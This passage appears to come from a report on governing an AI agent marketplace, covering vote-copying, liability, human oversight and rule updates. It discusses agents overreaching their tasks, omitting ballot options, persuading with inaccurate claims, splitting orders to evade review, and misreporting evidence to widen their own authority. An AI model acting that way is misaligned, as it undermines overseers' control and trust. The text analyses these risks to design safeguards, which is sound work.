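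All these tests had right answers, whereas a vote on a spending limit also involves preferences. In Ricaud and Galushko's study, model families kept returning to different themes when they wrote constitutions. Agents from different developers may therefore disagree more about rules than about exam questions, though none of these measurements establishes that they do.

It would also be wrong to shrink the firms' votes in proportion to the correlation. If seven firms want a higher limit, each firm's vote should count in full, even if their agents all run on the same model. The discount makes sense when a marketplace counts agents' votes because it trusts the agents' judgement. When agents only carry their firms' votes, a shared model is a reason to check that each agent has understood what its firm wants.

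### Limiting the influence of copies

The table compares five remedies, starting from the bus company's attempt to add 99 copies.

| Remedy | Effect on the 99 copies | A way around it | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per verified human | They add no votes | Pay people to lend their identities | Agents get no vote of their own, and firms need a separate rule |
| Cap on the total weight of agents | They can't increase the agents' total | Crowd other owners' agents out of the capped share | Owners who run only one agent |
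| A deposit, or stake, for each vote | Each copy needs its own deposit | Borrow the deposit and repay it after the vote | Small firms with little cash |
| Votes weighted by reputation | They start with little or no weight | Build many records at once, or buy old accounts | Honest newcomers |
| Limit per model family | They share one family's allowance | Misreport the model, or spread copies over several | Firms that chose a popular model |

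A check that an account belongs to a real person doesn't show who decides how the account votes. Someone could get 50 real people verified on the marketplace, run all their agents, and control all 50 votes.

A cap on agents' total votes protects human voters better than it protects other agents. Suppose all agents together get three votes, divided equally among them. If there are ten agents, the bus company's one agent has 0.3 of a vote. If the company then adds 99 copies, its 100 agents out of 109 hold about 2.75 of the three votes. The firms can prevent this by dividing the three votes equally among owners first, so that each owner's agents share 0.3 of a vote however many there are.

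Deposits deter copying less than their size suggests. At $1,000 per vote, 100 votes require $100,000, but the bus company gets the money back. If it borrows the full amount for a month at 5% a year, the votes cost it about $417 in interest. To deter copying, the deposit has to be at risk. For example, the marketplace could seize it from anyone caught running undeclared copies, but this again depends on proving who owns the copies.

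Reputation has the advantage that a new copy can't acquire it instantly. But it is hard to decide what should happen to an agent's good record when the agent gets a new model. If the record carries over, it may describe an agent that no longer exists, but if it lapses, the firm has a reason to put off security updates.

Limits per model family directly target the correlation between votes, but family names are a poor guide to it. Kohli's judges came from seven families but had only 2.2 effective votes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to almost every question that both got wrong. Measuring how agents vote would be more reliable, although it could penalise firms that agree for good reasons.

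The simplest arrangement for the ten firms is one vote each, with firms under common ownership counting as one. If they also want the agents' own judgement, they could add a small fixed allowance of votes for agents, divide it by owner, and use agents from different developers where possible.

### How splitting breaks quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets participants show how strongly they care about a decision. A participant can buy several votes, but v votes cost v² credits in total. The first vote costs one credit and the tenth costs 19, so participants can give a strong preference more weight, but one participant would need many credits to dominate.

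The rising price works only if each participant has one identity. If the bus company buys ten votes through one account, it pays 100 credits. If it opens ten accounts and buys one vote through each, it pays ten. In general, v votes spread over k accounts cost

$$k\left(\frac{v}{k}\right)^2=\frac{v^2}{k}.$$

Free credits make the problem worse. If every account receives 100 credits for each decision, one account can cast ten votes, while ten accounts can cast 100 in total. Separate owners can achieve the same effect by cooperating. For example, nine firms with no strong opinion could each cast one vote for the bus company in return for a discount.

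If every vote had the same price, ten votes would cost the bus company the same through any number of accounts, so it would gain nothing from splitting. But influence would then rise in direct proportion to spending, which quadratic voting is designed to prevent.

### A company that agents run

Copies also make it harder to establish who should answer for harm. Arbel and colleagues separate the problem of connecting an agent's action to a human principal ("thin" identity) from that of telling agents apart as lasting units with coherent goals ("thick" identity). Thick identity lets a penalty reach the agent that misbehaved. They think human liability alone won't be enough, because a careful owner often can't foresee or prevent what an agent does.

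To explain why penalties need thick identity, they describe identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will volunteer for the punishment while Betty carries on. A marketplace that fines one copy of an agent could face either situation.

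One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It would be a legal person, meaning an entity that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Ordinary companies already have this status, which doesn't imply that they have feelings or should vote. Humans would own each A-corp, and a public register would record them, but AI systems would run it.

An A-corp acts through cryptographic keys. The bus company might give its main buying agent the master key. That agent could then give one copy a token for comparing prices and another copy a token for placing orders of up to $5,000. The foundry would check the token against the register and wouldn't need to know whether it was dealing with the same copy as yesterday. The A-corp would be responsible for anything done with a valid token, even by a rogue copy. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the owner has formal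 authority, while the agent with the master key has much of the real authority.

Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp to develop coherent goals for the following reasons:

1. An agent needs resources, especially computing power, to pursue any goal.
2. The A-corp holds those resources, and anyone with the master key can spend them.
3. An agent with the master key therefore has reason to share broad powers only with agents that have the same goals, and to give others narrow tokens.
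4. A-corps that share power carelessly lose their money and computing power, so the survivors tend to be the ones whose agents pull in the same direction.

For example, two copies of a model might be told to book flights, one to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. If the first copy holds the key, it might let the second compare taxi prices but not buy a ticket. The second has reason to accept these terms, because without an A-corp it can't buy anything.

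This argument is more convincing about coherence than about stability. It explains why an A-corp's agents might want the same thing at one time, but not why they would still want it next year. A model update could change the goals of the agent that holds the master key, and the A-corp would suffer in the market only if the change lost it money. A coherent A-corp can also pursue a harmful goal, and a badly run one may harm other people before selection removes it.

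The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly serve crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents will seek resources anyway, and that the law can trace and confiscate what an A-corp owns. They would eventually require agents that take significant public actions to use an A-corp, because voluntary registration does little for a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car.

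They also favour limited liability, so the owner normally risks only the money put into the A-corp. If the bus company puts $50,000 into an A-corp whose agents cause $200,000 of harm, the victims may recover only a quarter of their losses. Courts can make owners pay more if they left the company badly underfunded or used it for fraud, but the victims would first have to convince the court that this happened.

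The A-corp doesn't solve the counting problem either. Arbel and colleagues doubt that owners would create one for every copy, because each needs registration and capital, and they point out that AT&T hasn't formed millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. But owners might create many more A-corps if each one had a vote.

### One responsible person behind every copy

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes making the agent a registered object. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would attach each agent to one or more identified legal persons, such as the bus company. Machine-readable legal instruments, including contracts, would state what the agent may do, and software would check each act against them before it went ahead.

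An agent and all its copies would act under authority from one responsible legal person. The registry would list each copy beneath the agent that created it, with permissions no wider than its creator's. The rules could limit how many copies an agent makes and whether those copies can make their own. If the bus company withdrew its main buying agent's authority, every copy below that agent would lose its authority too.

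Copies could also overwhelm the manager responsible for them. Each may refer difficult cases to the manager, and 100 copies can send far more requests than one person can read. Blycha and colleagues would therefore cap the rate of requests from the whole group. If the copies exceed the cap, the software restricts what they may do or stops further copying until the manager catches up. An agent may not approve a request from a copy it created, since that would return the decision to the group being overseen.

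AULA cannot stop someone from copying an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, onto their own hardware. It relies on banks, suppliers and other registered parties to refuse unregistered agents. A contract can make the bus company liable for its undeclared copies, but somebody still has to prove where the copies came from.

The safeguards' failures can be correlated too. Three checks that each miss 10% of unlawful acts will together miss one in 1,000 if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail on the same acts. Blycha and colleagues propose separating the checks across different mechanisms, models and organisations, but Kohli's results suggest that using different models may help less than it appears to.

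AULA provides thin identity and leaves the agent with no assets to lose. That seems the better starting point for today's purchasing agents, because the bus company has money and a reputation, while Arbel and colleagues' direct evidence that agents respond to legal penalties comes from an online simulation. The case for A-corps would be stronger for agents that run for years with little supervision and whose owners can do little to prevent harm.

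### Harm from a rule that both sides passed

Courts have already dealt with harm from one organisation's AI system. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Responsibility is harder to assign when humans and agents pass a rule together, because the harm may come from a decision that no single organisation made.

Suppose the council votes to let buyers skip a certificate check when the seller has a good reputation, with all three humans and two of the four agents in favor. A seller with an excellent record then ships defective discs, the bus company fits them without checking, and a passenger is hurt. The passenger has an obvious claim against the seller and perhaps one against the bus company. But the check might have caught the defect, so those who voted to waive it, and the operator whose software applied the new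 rule, may share the blame.

The rule needed four votes, including two from humans, and it got five. It would still have passed if any one supporter had voted against it, so each of the five can argue in their defence that their vote made no difference. The law therefore needs some form of joint responsibility. Otherwise, the passenger could have a claim against the decision, but nobody would be liable to pay.

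The two agents' votes also raise the question of who is liable for them. If only the human members are liable, they have to answer for votes they didn't cast, and they may refuse to approve anything the agents support. If the agents' owners are liable, they have good reason to control how the agents vote, which would turn the agents' own votes back into proxy votes. An A-corp with a seat on the council could at least pay for its own decisions, if it had enough money or insurance.

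Blycha and colleagues want developers, deployers, platform operators and trading partners to divide responsibility by contract in advance, so that insurers can price the risk. This works well among firms that sign the contract, but it isn't enough on its own because the passenger hasn't signed anything. Blycha and colleagues also consider it an open question whether deployers should be strictly liable, meaning liable even when they are not at fault.

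One workable arrangement would let the passenger claim the full amount from the operator, which would then recover the council's share from the members who voted for the rule. If that share were $500,000, each of the five yes votes would carry $100,000 of liability, and an owner of both agents that voted yes would owe $200,000. Copying agents to gain votes would be less attractive because each extra yes vote would add liability. But members could avoid liability by always voting no, even when the existing rule is more dangerous than its replacement.

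### Appeals from outside

Compensation wouldn't restore the certificate check. The injured passenger may also want to challenge the rule, and other passengers may want to do so before anyone else is hurt. None of them has a vote in the marketplace or a contract with the operator.

The first step in holding agents to account is finding the right party. In the scheme of Arbel and colleagues, the register would identify the A-corp behind a transaction, and signed tokens would show which authority it used. The public register would also link the A-corp to its owner, whose name trading partners wouldn't ordinarily see in a transaction. The records have to outlast the agents, since some of the copies involved may have stopped running months earlier. AULA would make records of the copies' acts available to the person responsible for them, but the passenger would also need a right to see those records.

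A challenge to the rule must go to someone who can change it. The marketplace could appoint a human reviewer who has no seat on the council and no financial link to the firms, and let that person restore the certificate check while considering a complaint. Otherwise, buyers could go on fitting unchecked discs during an appeal, which might take three months. The reviewer would see the votes, the reasons and the log of skipped checks, and would have to answer within a fixed time. A passenger who disagreed with the answer could still go to court.

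With open appeals, a competitor could mount another Sybil attack by sending 1,000 agents to file complaints, either to get the rule suspended or to crowd out the passenger's case. A deposit would discourage this, but it would also discourage an injured person with little money. It would be better to count complainants by the person or company behind them, and to treat repeated complaints from the same source as one. The competitor would then get one hearing however many agents it sent, while 40 passengers from the same bus would each get their own.

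## Do humans keep real control when agents do most of the work?

In the marketplace, a human reviewer can restore a certificate check and two council members can suspend a rule, but these powers give them control only if they know when to use them. When agents produce most of the proposals and the information about them, people can keep all their formal rights and legal oversight duties, including their vetoes, and still decide very little. In experiments, people approved many actions they could have stopped. It is much less certain how far this loss of control could go across a whole society.

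### A model of formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole use a small model to explain why a boss who has the right to overrule a subordinate often doesn't. The subordinate in their model is a human employee, but the bus company's buying agent can take that role, with a manager as the boss.

1. The company must choose between several projects, such as different suppliers for next year's brake discs. They all look alike at first, and at least one would be very bad for each side, so neither wants to pick blindly.
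2. One project is best for the manager and worth B. One is best for the agent and worth b. They may or may not be the same project.
3. Both investigate. The manager learns what every project is worth with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The agent does so with probability e. A higher probability takes more effort.
4. If the agent has learned the values, it recommends its favourite.
5. An informed manager picks the manager's favourite. An uninformed manager accepts the recommendation, because on average it is better than doing nothing. If neither side has learned anything, nothing happens.

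The agent's choice therefore stands with probability

$$(1-E)\,e.$$

With E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, this is 81%. The manager, who holds the formal right throughout, makes the choice 10% of the time, and the company does nothing in the remaining 9%.

This may still be a good bargain. Let k be the fraction of B that the manager gets, on average, from the agent's favourite project. Before the cost of investigating, the manager expects

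$$EB+(1-E)\,e\,k\,B.$$

If k = 0.9, this comes to 0.83B, compared with 0.1B for a manager who works alone. If k = 0.3, it is only 0.34B. But a manager who has stopped investigating will have trouble telling whether k is 0.9 or 0.3.

Better agents also give the manager less reason to investigate. A small increase in E is worth (1 − ke)B per unit. With k = 0.9, this value falls from 0.55B to 0.19B as the agent improves from e = 0.5 to e = 0.9. Even a perfectly diligent manager, unaffected by boredom or habit, would therefore check less.

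### Where AI agents fit the model badly

In the model, b stands for things such as perks and career prospects. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) claims that an AI agent has no interest in gaining authority, so power moves to whoever designs and configures it. That is a useful warning about suppliers, but it probably goes too far, since training can also give agents leanings that nobody intended. The model requires only that the agent's recommendations differ from what an informed manager would choose, whatever the reason.

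Aghion and Tirole's argument about effort applies less well to AI agents. A human subordinate who expects the boss to interfere has less reason to look for good projects. They conclude that a firm does best when its managers supervise somewhat more people than they can handle, because an overloaded boss interferes less. An AI agent presumably doesn't lose motivation when someone checks its work, which removes most of this reason for leaving it alone.

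The motivation problem may instead lie with the humans. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) summarises a model in which a firm withholds authority from a better AI system so that its staff keep investing in their own judgement. There is little evidence on such choices. Of the 120 papers on human-centred workplaces that the review covered, only 14 dealt with who holds decision authority.

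The basic model also assumes that following the agent's recommendation never leaves the manager worse off than doing nothing, but a buying agent could recommend discs that crack. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one project is harmful, an uninformed boss can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate discloses evidence that the proposed project is not the harmful one. Formal authority then still gives the boss some control, provided the boss can verify the evidence.

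The most doubtful assumption is that the manager either knows everything or knows nothing, and can tell which. A manager who learns about brake discs mainly from the agent's summaries may wrongly believe they are informed. The agent then influences E itself, so the formula understates the agent's control.

### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose the marketplace's agents make 10,000 proposals a day and each takes two minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight hours each without a break. One person can review 240 proposals in a shift, or 2.4% of them. If that person judges all 240 correctly, E is 0.024, and with e = 0.9 the agents' choices stand 88% of the time. A person who skimmed all 10,000 in one shift would have less than three seconds for each.

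Cheap agents make it harder for humans to keep real control. In Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss with many subordinates, only the fixed cost of each subordinate, such as a wage, keeps the boss from hiring without limit. Agents cost much less than employees, so a company may have reason to keep adding them long after supervision has become nominal.

Limited human attention is less of a problem when people review changes to the rules themselves, because the rules rarely change. The bigger risks are that a proposal may leave out relevant information and that an agent may argue for it persuasively.

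### Approving by habit

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

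| Arrangement | Participants | Average requests per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The person's own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The standing rules did worst, mainly because people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then usually said yes when the agent asked. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

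Some of these approvals may have been sensible, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group did. Excluding that action lowers the group's approval rate from 40% to 32%. But 35% of the group also let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. The comparison between groups is weaker than the overall finding because Yan filled some of the last group's places without random assignment, and participants who chose "never" didn't see the requests they had ruled out.

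Fatigue alone doesn't explain Yan's results, since the group with the most requests approved the smallest share of overreach. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for fatigue to set in. Over longer periods, many people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. Because these are all reports of failures, they don't show how often automatic approval goes well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An agent that learns its principal's wishes from past approvals could therefore get them wrong.

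People who pay attention can still miss mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who read a list of an agent's steps, with summaries, overlooked small errors that had large effects.

E may also decline over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply an observation from 1983 known as the irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to step in. A manager who hasn't bought a brake disc for three years will find the agent's next proposal harder to judge. Their position paper relies largely on studies of other kinds of automation and of people who use AI systems, and it remains uncertain how quickly supervisors of agents lose their skills.

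### Choosing what people see

Suppose the bus company's agent prepares the vote on the spending limit and offers the firms a choice of $15,000, $20,000 or $30,000. It leaves out $12,000, which would be enough for nearly every bulk discount. The firms vote freely and every figure in the proposal is correct, but the agent has excluded what may be the best option. In Aghion and Tirole's model, too, the party without formal authority chooses which of its findings to pass on.

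Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers sign off. Vendors limit what such a system will recommend. Park used 20 scenarios with two options each to compare an open-weight model before and after its developer trained it to follow values such as safety and honesty. After this training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason. Leading commercial models were similarly rigid or more so. In separate ranking tasks, the training also changed which stakeholders the model favoured.

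A firm that wants different options may therefore be unable to get them by rewording its request. But Park measured the systems' recommendations, not what managers did with them. A manager who knows the market could write $12,000 on the ballot.

AI can also give people more information. Jørgensen and Heide (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, expect it to make boards less dependent on executives for information. In the model's terms, this would raise E. Their expectation seems plausible where the directors' tool gets its data independently of the people or agents it helps them check. However, the article offers no measurements, and Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, a board-software company.

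### Persuasion

Even if the list of options is complete, an agent may win the argument because it argues better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a British policy question by text with an AI system or a human, and measured their agreement on a 100-point scale. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours to research them. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

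The AI systems' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and it only tied with debaters, who had since received extra coaching. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments that also found that including more facts was a main driver of persuasion. Their results conflict on whether tailoring a message to the individual helps.

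Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

Most of the AI's effect was temporary. Among people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again after five to ten months, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This later decline helps little when a manager approves a proposal on the day of the conversation and the proposal then takes effect.

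These experiments differ greatly from a purchasing decision. The participants were survey-takers with nothing at stake, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. A manager who knows brake discs well should be harder to mislead, but perhaps only slightly. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

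### From one manager to a whole society

The manager in Aghion and Tirole's model regains control simply by learning enough, because everyone still respects the formal right. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose this option too, without any sudden takeover. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

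1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people in order to function.
2. AI systems increasingly replace human labour and thought, which weakens both kinds of influence.
3. Where institutions already reward the wrong things, AI systems pursue those rewards more effectively.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn change the economy.
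5. The loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and end in an existential catastrophe.

In the parts marketplace, a firm that pays managers to read proposals has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't. Each firm may then cut those managers, even though no firm wanted a market without human oversight. Mechanics might no longer have anyone to complain to about bad parts.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. If progress stalled, or agents remained poor at some essential work, people would keep some of their bargaining power. Another objection is that people could have influence without working, since they could own shares in the firms that use AI and governments could tax those firms. But shares and taxes help only if courts and legislatures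 keep enforcing the claims of people whose work is no longer needed. Many states look after pensioners whose work they don't need, but pensioners vote, and the officials and soldiers who carry out the law are people who expect to grow old.

The experiments on approval and persuasion support at most the second step, since they show people making little use of the controls they have. They don't show whether the losses would reinforce each other across a society or become irreversible. The case for the later steps rests on reasoning about incentives, and by the time anyone could test it directly, it might be too late to act on the result.

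### Reviewing a sample

A reviewer who can't read everything can read a random sample. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 daily proposals are bad, and the reviewer checks 240. If the reviewer recognises every bad proposal, the chance of finding at least one is about 91%. If the reviewer mistakenly approves 40% of the bad ones, as Yan's first group did with overreach, it is about 77%. Sampling is therefore a good way to learn that something is wrong, but a poor way to stop a single disastrous order, which has a 97.6% chance of not being sampled.

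Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the proposals to measure how many the reviewers catch. This would let the marketplace estimate E rather than guess it, at least for the kinds of error planted. They also suggest leaving a share of decisions entirely to humans, partly to preserve their skills. Neither suggestion has test results yet.

### Reserving the important decisions

People could instead concentrate on a few high-stakes decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending every action to a reviewer who gets tired can be less safe than sending fewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also accepts that humans can't approve every action. It proposes setting human involvement by an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, with looser approval for agents that prove reliable. If the marketplace reserves 50 proposals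 a day for human review, one reviewer has almost ten minutes for each.

Somebody has to choose the 50 proposals that go to the reviewer. Yan also tested a language model that sorted agents' tools by their consequences, on a set that deliberately included ambiguous and dangerous ones. In a simulation of "never" rules, it let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have stopped. At that rate, seven of 50 important proposals would never reach the reviewer. An agent could also avoid review by splitting a large order into smaller ones that each fall below the threshold.

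Sending a decision to a person also doesn't ensure that the person really makes it. The model in Yan's second group referred all seven overreach actions to people, who approved 46% of them. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is meaningful only when the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. Aghion and Tirole's footnote suggests a stricter rule for reserved decisions, under which a proposal is rejected unless its evidence rules out serious harm. The foundry would then have to supply a certificate that the manager can check with its issuer, and the company would lose some good orders because they lacked the paperwork.

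### Advisers who disagree

A second agent could argue against each proposal. Park cites a 1999 paper by the economists Dewatripont and Tirole, who reasoned that advocates give selective information. Competition between advocates limits the damage, they argued, because the losing side can appeal. An opposing agent would have a reason to mention the missing $12,000 option.

Rival advisers are therefore a promising answer to agenda control, but less so to false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants couldn't recognise false claims, and a second adviser that writes quickly might only double the number of them. Limits on length and speed would help the manager keep up. However, no one in these experiments watched two AI advocates argue, and two that run on the same model may overlook the same option.

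### Slower rule changes

Aghion and Tirole also consider a boss who decides how long to investigate before approving a project. The more urgent the decision, the sooner the boss stops investigating and approves. A 30-day wait before a vote on the spending limit would reduce that time pressure. The wait would be a minor inconvenience for a rule that changes once a year, but it is useless for 10,000 daily orders.

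The wait gives people time to check, but no reason to do so. In the same model, a boss who trusts the subordinate enough approves without checking, however much time there is. A delay also keeps a bad rule in force for longer, so the marketplace might require a delay for raising the limit but not for restoring the old limit.

### Agents that review agents

Only software can read 10,000 proposals a day. In Yan's study, the reviewing model cut the number of requests for human approval from 18 to 10 without letting any overreach through. If it had blocked actions instead of referring them to a person, it would have prevented all overreach but also stopped three of the 11 necessary actions. The result comes from one model assessing 18 scripted actions once, based on neutral descriptions. An agent seeking approval might describe its own proposal less neutrally.

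A reviewing agent that can block proposals would also take over the decision the manager was supposed to keep. The manager would then have to check the reviewer, perhaps by sampling its refusals and planting errors for it to catch. This is far less work than reading every proposal but needs the same knowledge. If the company that supplies the buying agent also configures the reviewing agent, its engineers could influence both the proposals and the standard for passing them.

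## How would experience from operation change the rules?

Sampling proposals and planting errors can reveal problems in a marketplace, but somebody still has to turn those findings into a better rule. This takes several steps, and whoever controls one of them can influence the result. Agents could do much of the work, especially recording and testing. It is harder to agree on what counts as success and on how much a clean record proves.

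### From four missing deliveries to a new rule

Suppose the firms in the parts marketplace have raised the spending limit to $20,000 a day. The next month, four buying agents each pay $18,000 to a new seller that never ships anything. The table shows the response.

| Step | In the example | Possible holder | How the holder could bend the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Log every order, payment and delivery | The operator | Omit events that embarrass it |
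| Detect | Notice that four deliveries are missing | An auditing agent | Set the alarm threshold so high that little counts |
| Find the cause | Work out why the buyers lost their money | An investigator whom the firms choose | Blame a part of the system that the paying client doesn't run |
| Propose | Draft a lower limit or a check on sellers | Any firm or its agent | Offer only remedies that suit its own trade |
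| Decide | Vote on the draft | The ten firms | Vote to protect their own sales |
| Test | Try the new rule on past and current orders | The operator's engineers | Choose cases that the rule handles well |
| Deploy | Put the rule into the payment software | The operator | Delay it, or add quiet exceptions |
| Review | Compare losses before and after | An outside auditor | Pick a flattering measure or period |

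If the operator also runs the auditing agent, it is responsible for four of the eight steps without a vote on the limit. The firms would do better to give at least recording or testing to someone else.

The cause is often the hardest thing to establish. Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive, would have protected all $72,000. Restoring the old $5,000 limit looks like the more obvious response because that limit would have made each loss smaller, but the seller could still have taken $20,000 from the four buyers in a day. The log also shows the losses from the higher limit more clearly than its benefits, because nobody files a report when an agent gets a bulk discount.

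*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) recommends first running a new rule in "flag-only" mode, in which the software logs what the rule would have done but doesn't intervene. Suppose the draft rule requires escrow for sellers with fewer than 20 completed sales. A trial might show that it would catch every fraudulent order but also delay 60 honest ones, and the firms could then decide whether preventing the fraud justifies the delays. The trial can't show how sellers would adapt once the rule is in force. A dishonest seller could, for example, make 20 cheap sales first to avoid escrow.

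A new rule can also interact badly with old ones. In the framework of Kaptein and colleagues, each rule j gives a proposed action a probability π_j of violating it, and the software combines them into one score:

$$v = 1-\prod_j (1-\pi_j).$$

If ten rules each give an order a 5% chance of being a violation, the score is 40%. An eleventh such rule raises it to 43%. If the software stops anything above 42%, the eleventh rule blocks an order that the first ten allowed. The formula also treats the rules as independent, so it counts a late delivery twice if two rules react to it.

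Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet calibrated such scores against actual violations at scale. Their conceptual paper reports no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing software of this kind. One of their simpler recommendations, to number every version of the rules and log which version applied to each action, is useful despite these limits. Without that record, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an order broke the escrow rule or was placed before the rule took effect.

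### Three speeds of change

The marketplace can't hold a vote every time a seller looks suspicious, so automatic adjustment moves a limit within seconds or hours, inside a range the firms have set, such as $5,000 to $20,000. Ordinary rule changes take days or weeks. For example, seven of the ten firms might vote to alter that range or adopt the escrow rule. Constitutional amendments, such as a change in who votes or who controls the log, need wider agreement because those rules are entrenched, and may take months.

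Larger changes should also require more evidence. One strange payment is enough to pause a seller for an afternoon. A new rule for all sellers should wait until somebody has investigated the cause, and an amendment should be reserved for problems that ordinary rules have repeatedly failed to fix.

Software that adjusts a limit must not be able to change the range allowed for that limit, or this fast process will take over decisions that belong to slower ones. The software should usually tighten limits more readily than it loosens them, because an hour of missed purchases tends to cost less than an hour of fraud. But a company could exploit this by filing false complaints about a competitor just before the competitor's big sale, so an automatic restriction could lapse after 48 hours unless a person confirms it.

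### Authority that follows the evidence

Dixon's delegation policy is a detailed proposal for automatic adjustment. It changes α, the weight that an organisation gives to its AI system's recommendation. Suppose the buying agent recommends a limit of $20,000 and an independently validated process recommends $5,000, so the limit in force is $5,000 + $15,000 × α. One update could go as follows, with invented numbers:

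1. The company starts from yesterday's belief that the market is normal with a probability of 80% and disrupted by fraud with a probability of 20%.
2. It allows for change overnight. If a normal market stays normal 90% of the time and a disrupted one recovers 20% of the time, the chance of a normal market today is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The chance of a disrupted one is 0.24.
3. The AI system reads today's complaints and reports evidence that favours disruption by 70 to 30. Bayes' rule combines this with the prediction:

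$$P(\text{disrupted})=\frac{0.7\times 0.24}{0.7\times 0.24+0.3\times 0.76}\approx 0.42.$$

4. The company calculates what Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk, BaR = H(1 + D)C. H measures uncertainty, from 0 when the company is sure to 1 when it is evenly divided. D measures how far the belief has moved since yesterday, and C is the expected loss. If the loss is 0.1 in a normal market and 1 in a disrupted one, then H = 0.983, D = 0.130 and C = 0.482, so BaR is about 0.535.
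5. The company chooses a new α. Dixon's full method compares a short list of weights and looks ahead to later decisions. A one-day version with simple weights maximises

$$\alpha-\alpha\,\text{BaR}-\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2.$$

The first term is the gain from following the AI system, the second is a penalty for relying on it when risk is high, and the third is a penalty for departing from the validated process. The best choice is α = 1 − BaR. If yesterday's belief was stable, BaR was about 0.20 and α about 0.80. Today α falls to 0.46, and the limit from about $17,000 to about $12,000.

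The weak point is the third step, because the AI system supplies the evidence that determines its own authority. If the system had favoured a normal market by 90 to 10, the limit would have risen to about $19,500. Dixon proves that changing only the system's stated confidence can't change α. But a system that overlooks complaints, or describes the market as calmer than it is, can still widen its own authority. Dixon's method also tracks past reliability, but this helps only after the errors are discovered. It would be safer to take the evidence from delivery records that the buying agent can't edit.

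Belief-at-Risk (BaR) can also be misleadingly low when a company is almost certain of a bad outcome. If the company settled on a 99% probability of disruption, its uncertainty would nearly vanish and BaR would drop to about 0.08. The one-day version would then set a limit of almost $19,000 even though the market was full of fraud. The full method also counts expected gains and operational risk, which should prevent this, and Dixon allows for other risk measures. Firms should still test this case before they trust the formula.

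So far Dixon has tested the policy on simulated investments and replayed market data. In simulations it beat five simpler rules in three of four settings. When the AI system was always poor, a rule that moved quickly towards the validated process did slightly better. The score used in these comparisons favoured the policy because it penalised delegation under risk, much as the policy's own objective does. On risk-adjusted returns alone, the policy tied with a simple confidence threshold in average rank.

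With an excellent AI system, the policy's caution reduced average annual growth from 8.9% to 6.1%. With a system that broke down, growth was 5.6% under the policy and −2.5% without it. In one replay, Dixon gradually improved the quality of the evidence, and the weight on the AI system rose from 0.26 to 0.76 as intended. Yet the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. The policy can therefore respond correctly to better evidence and still leave the organisation worse off.

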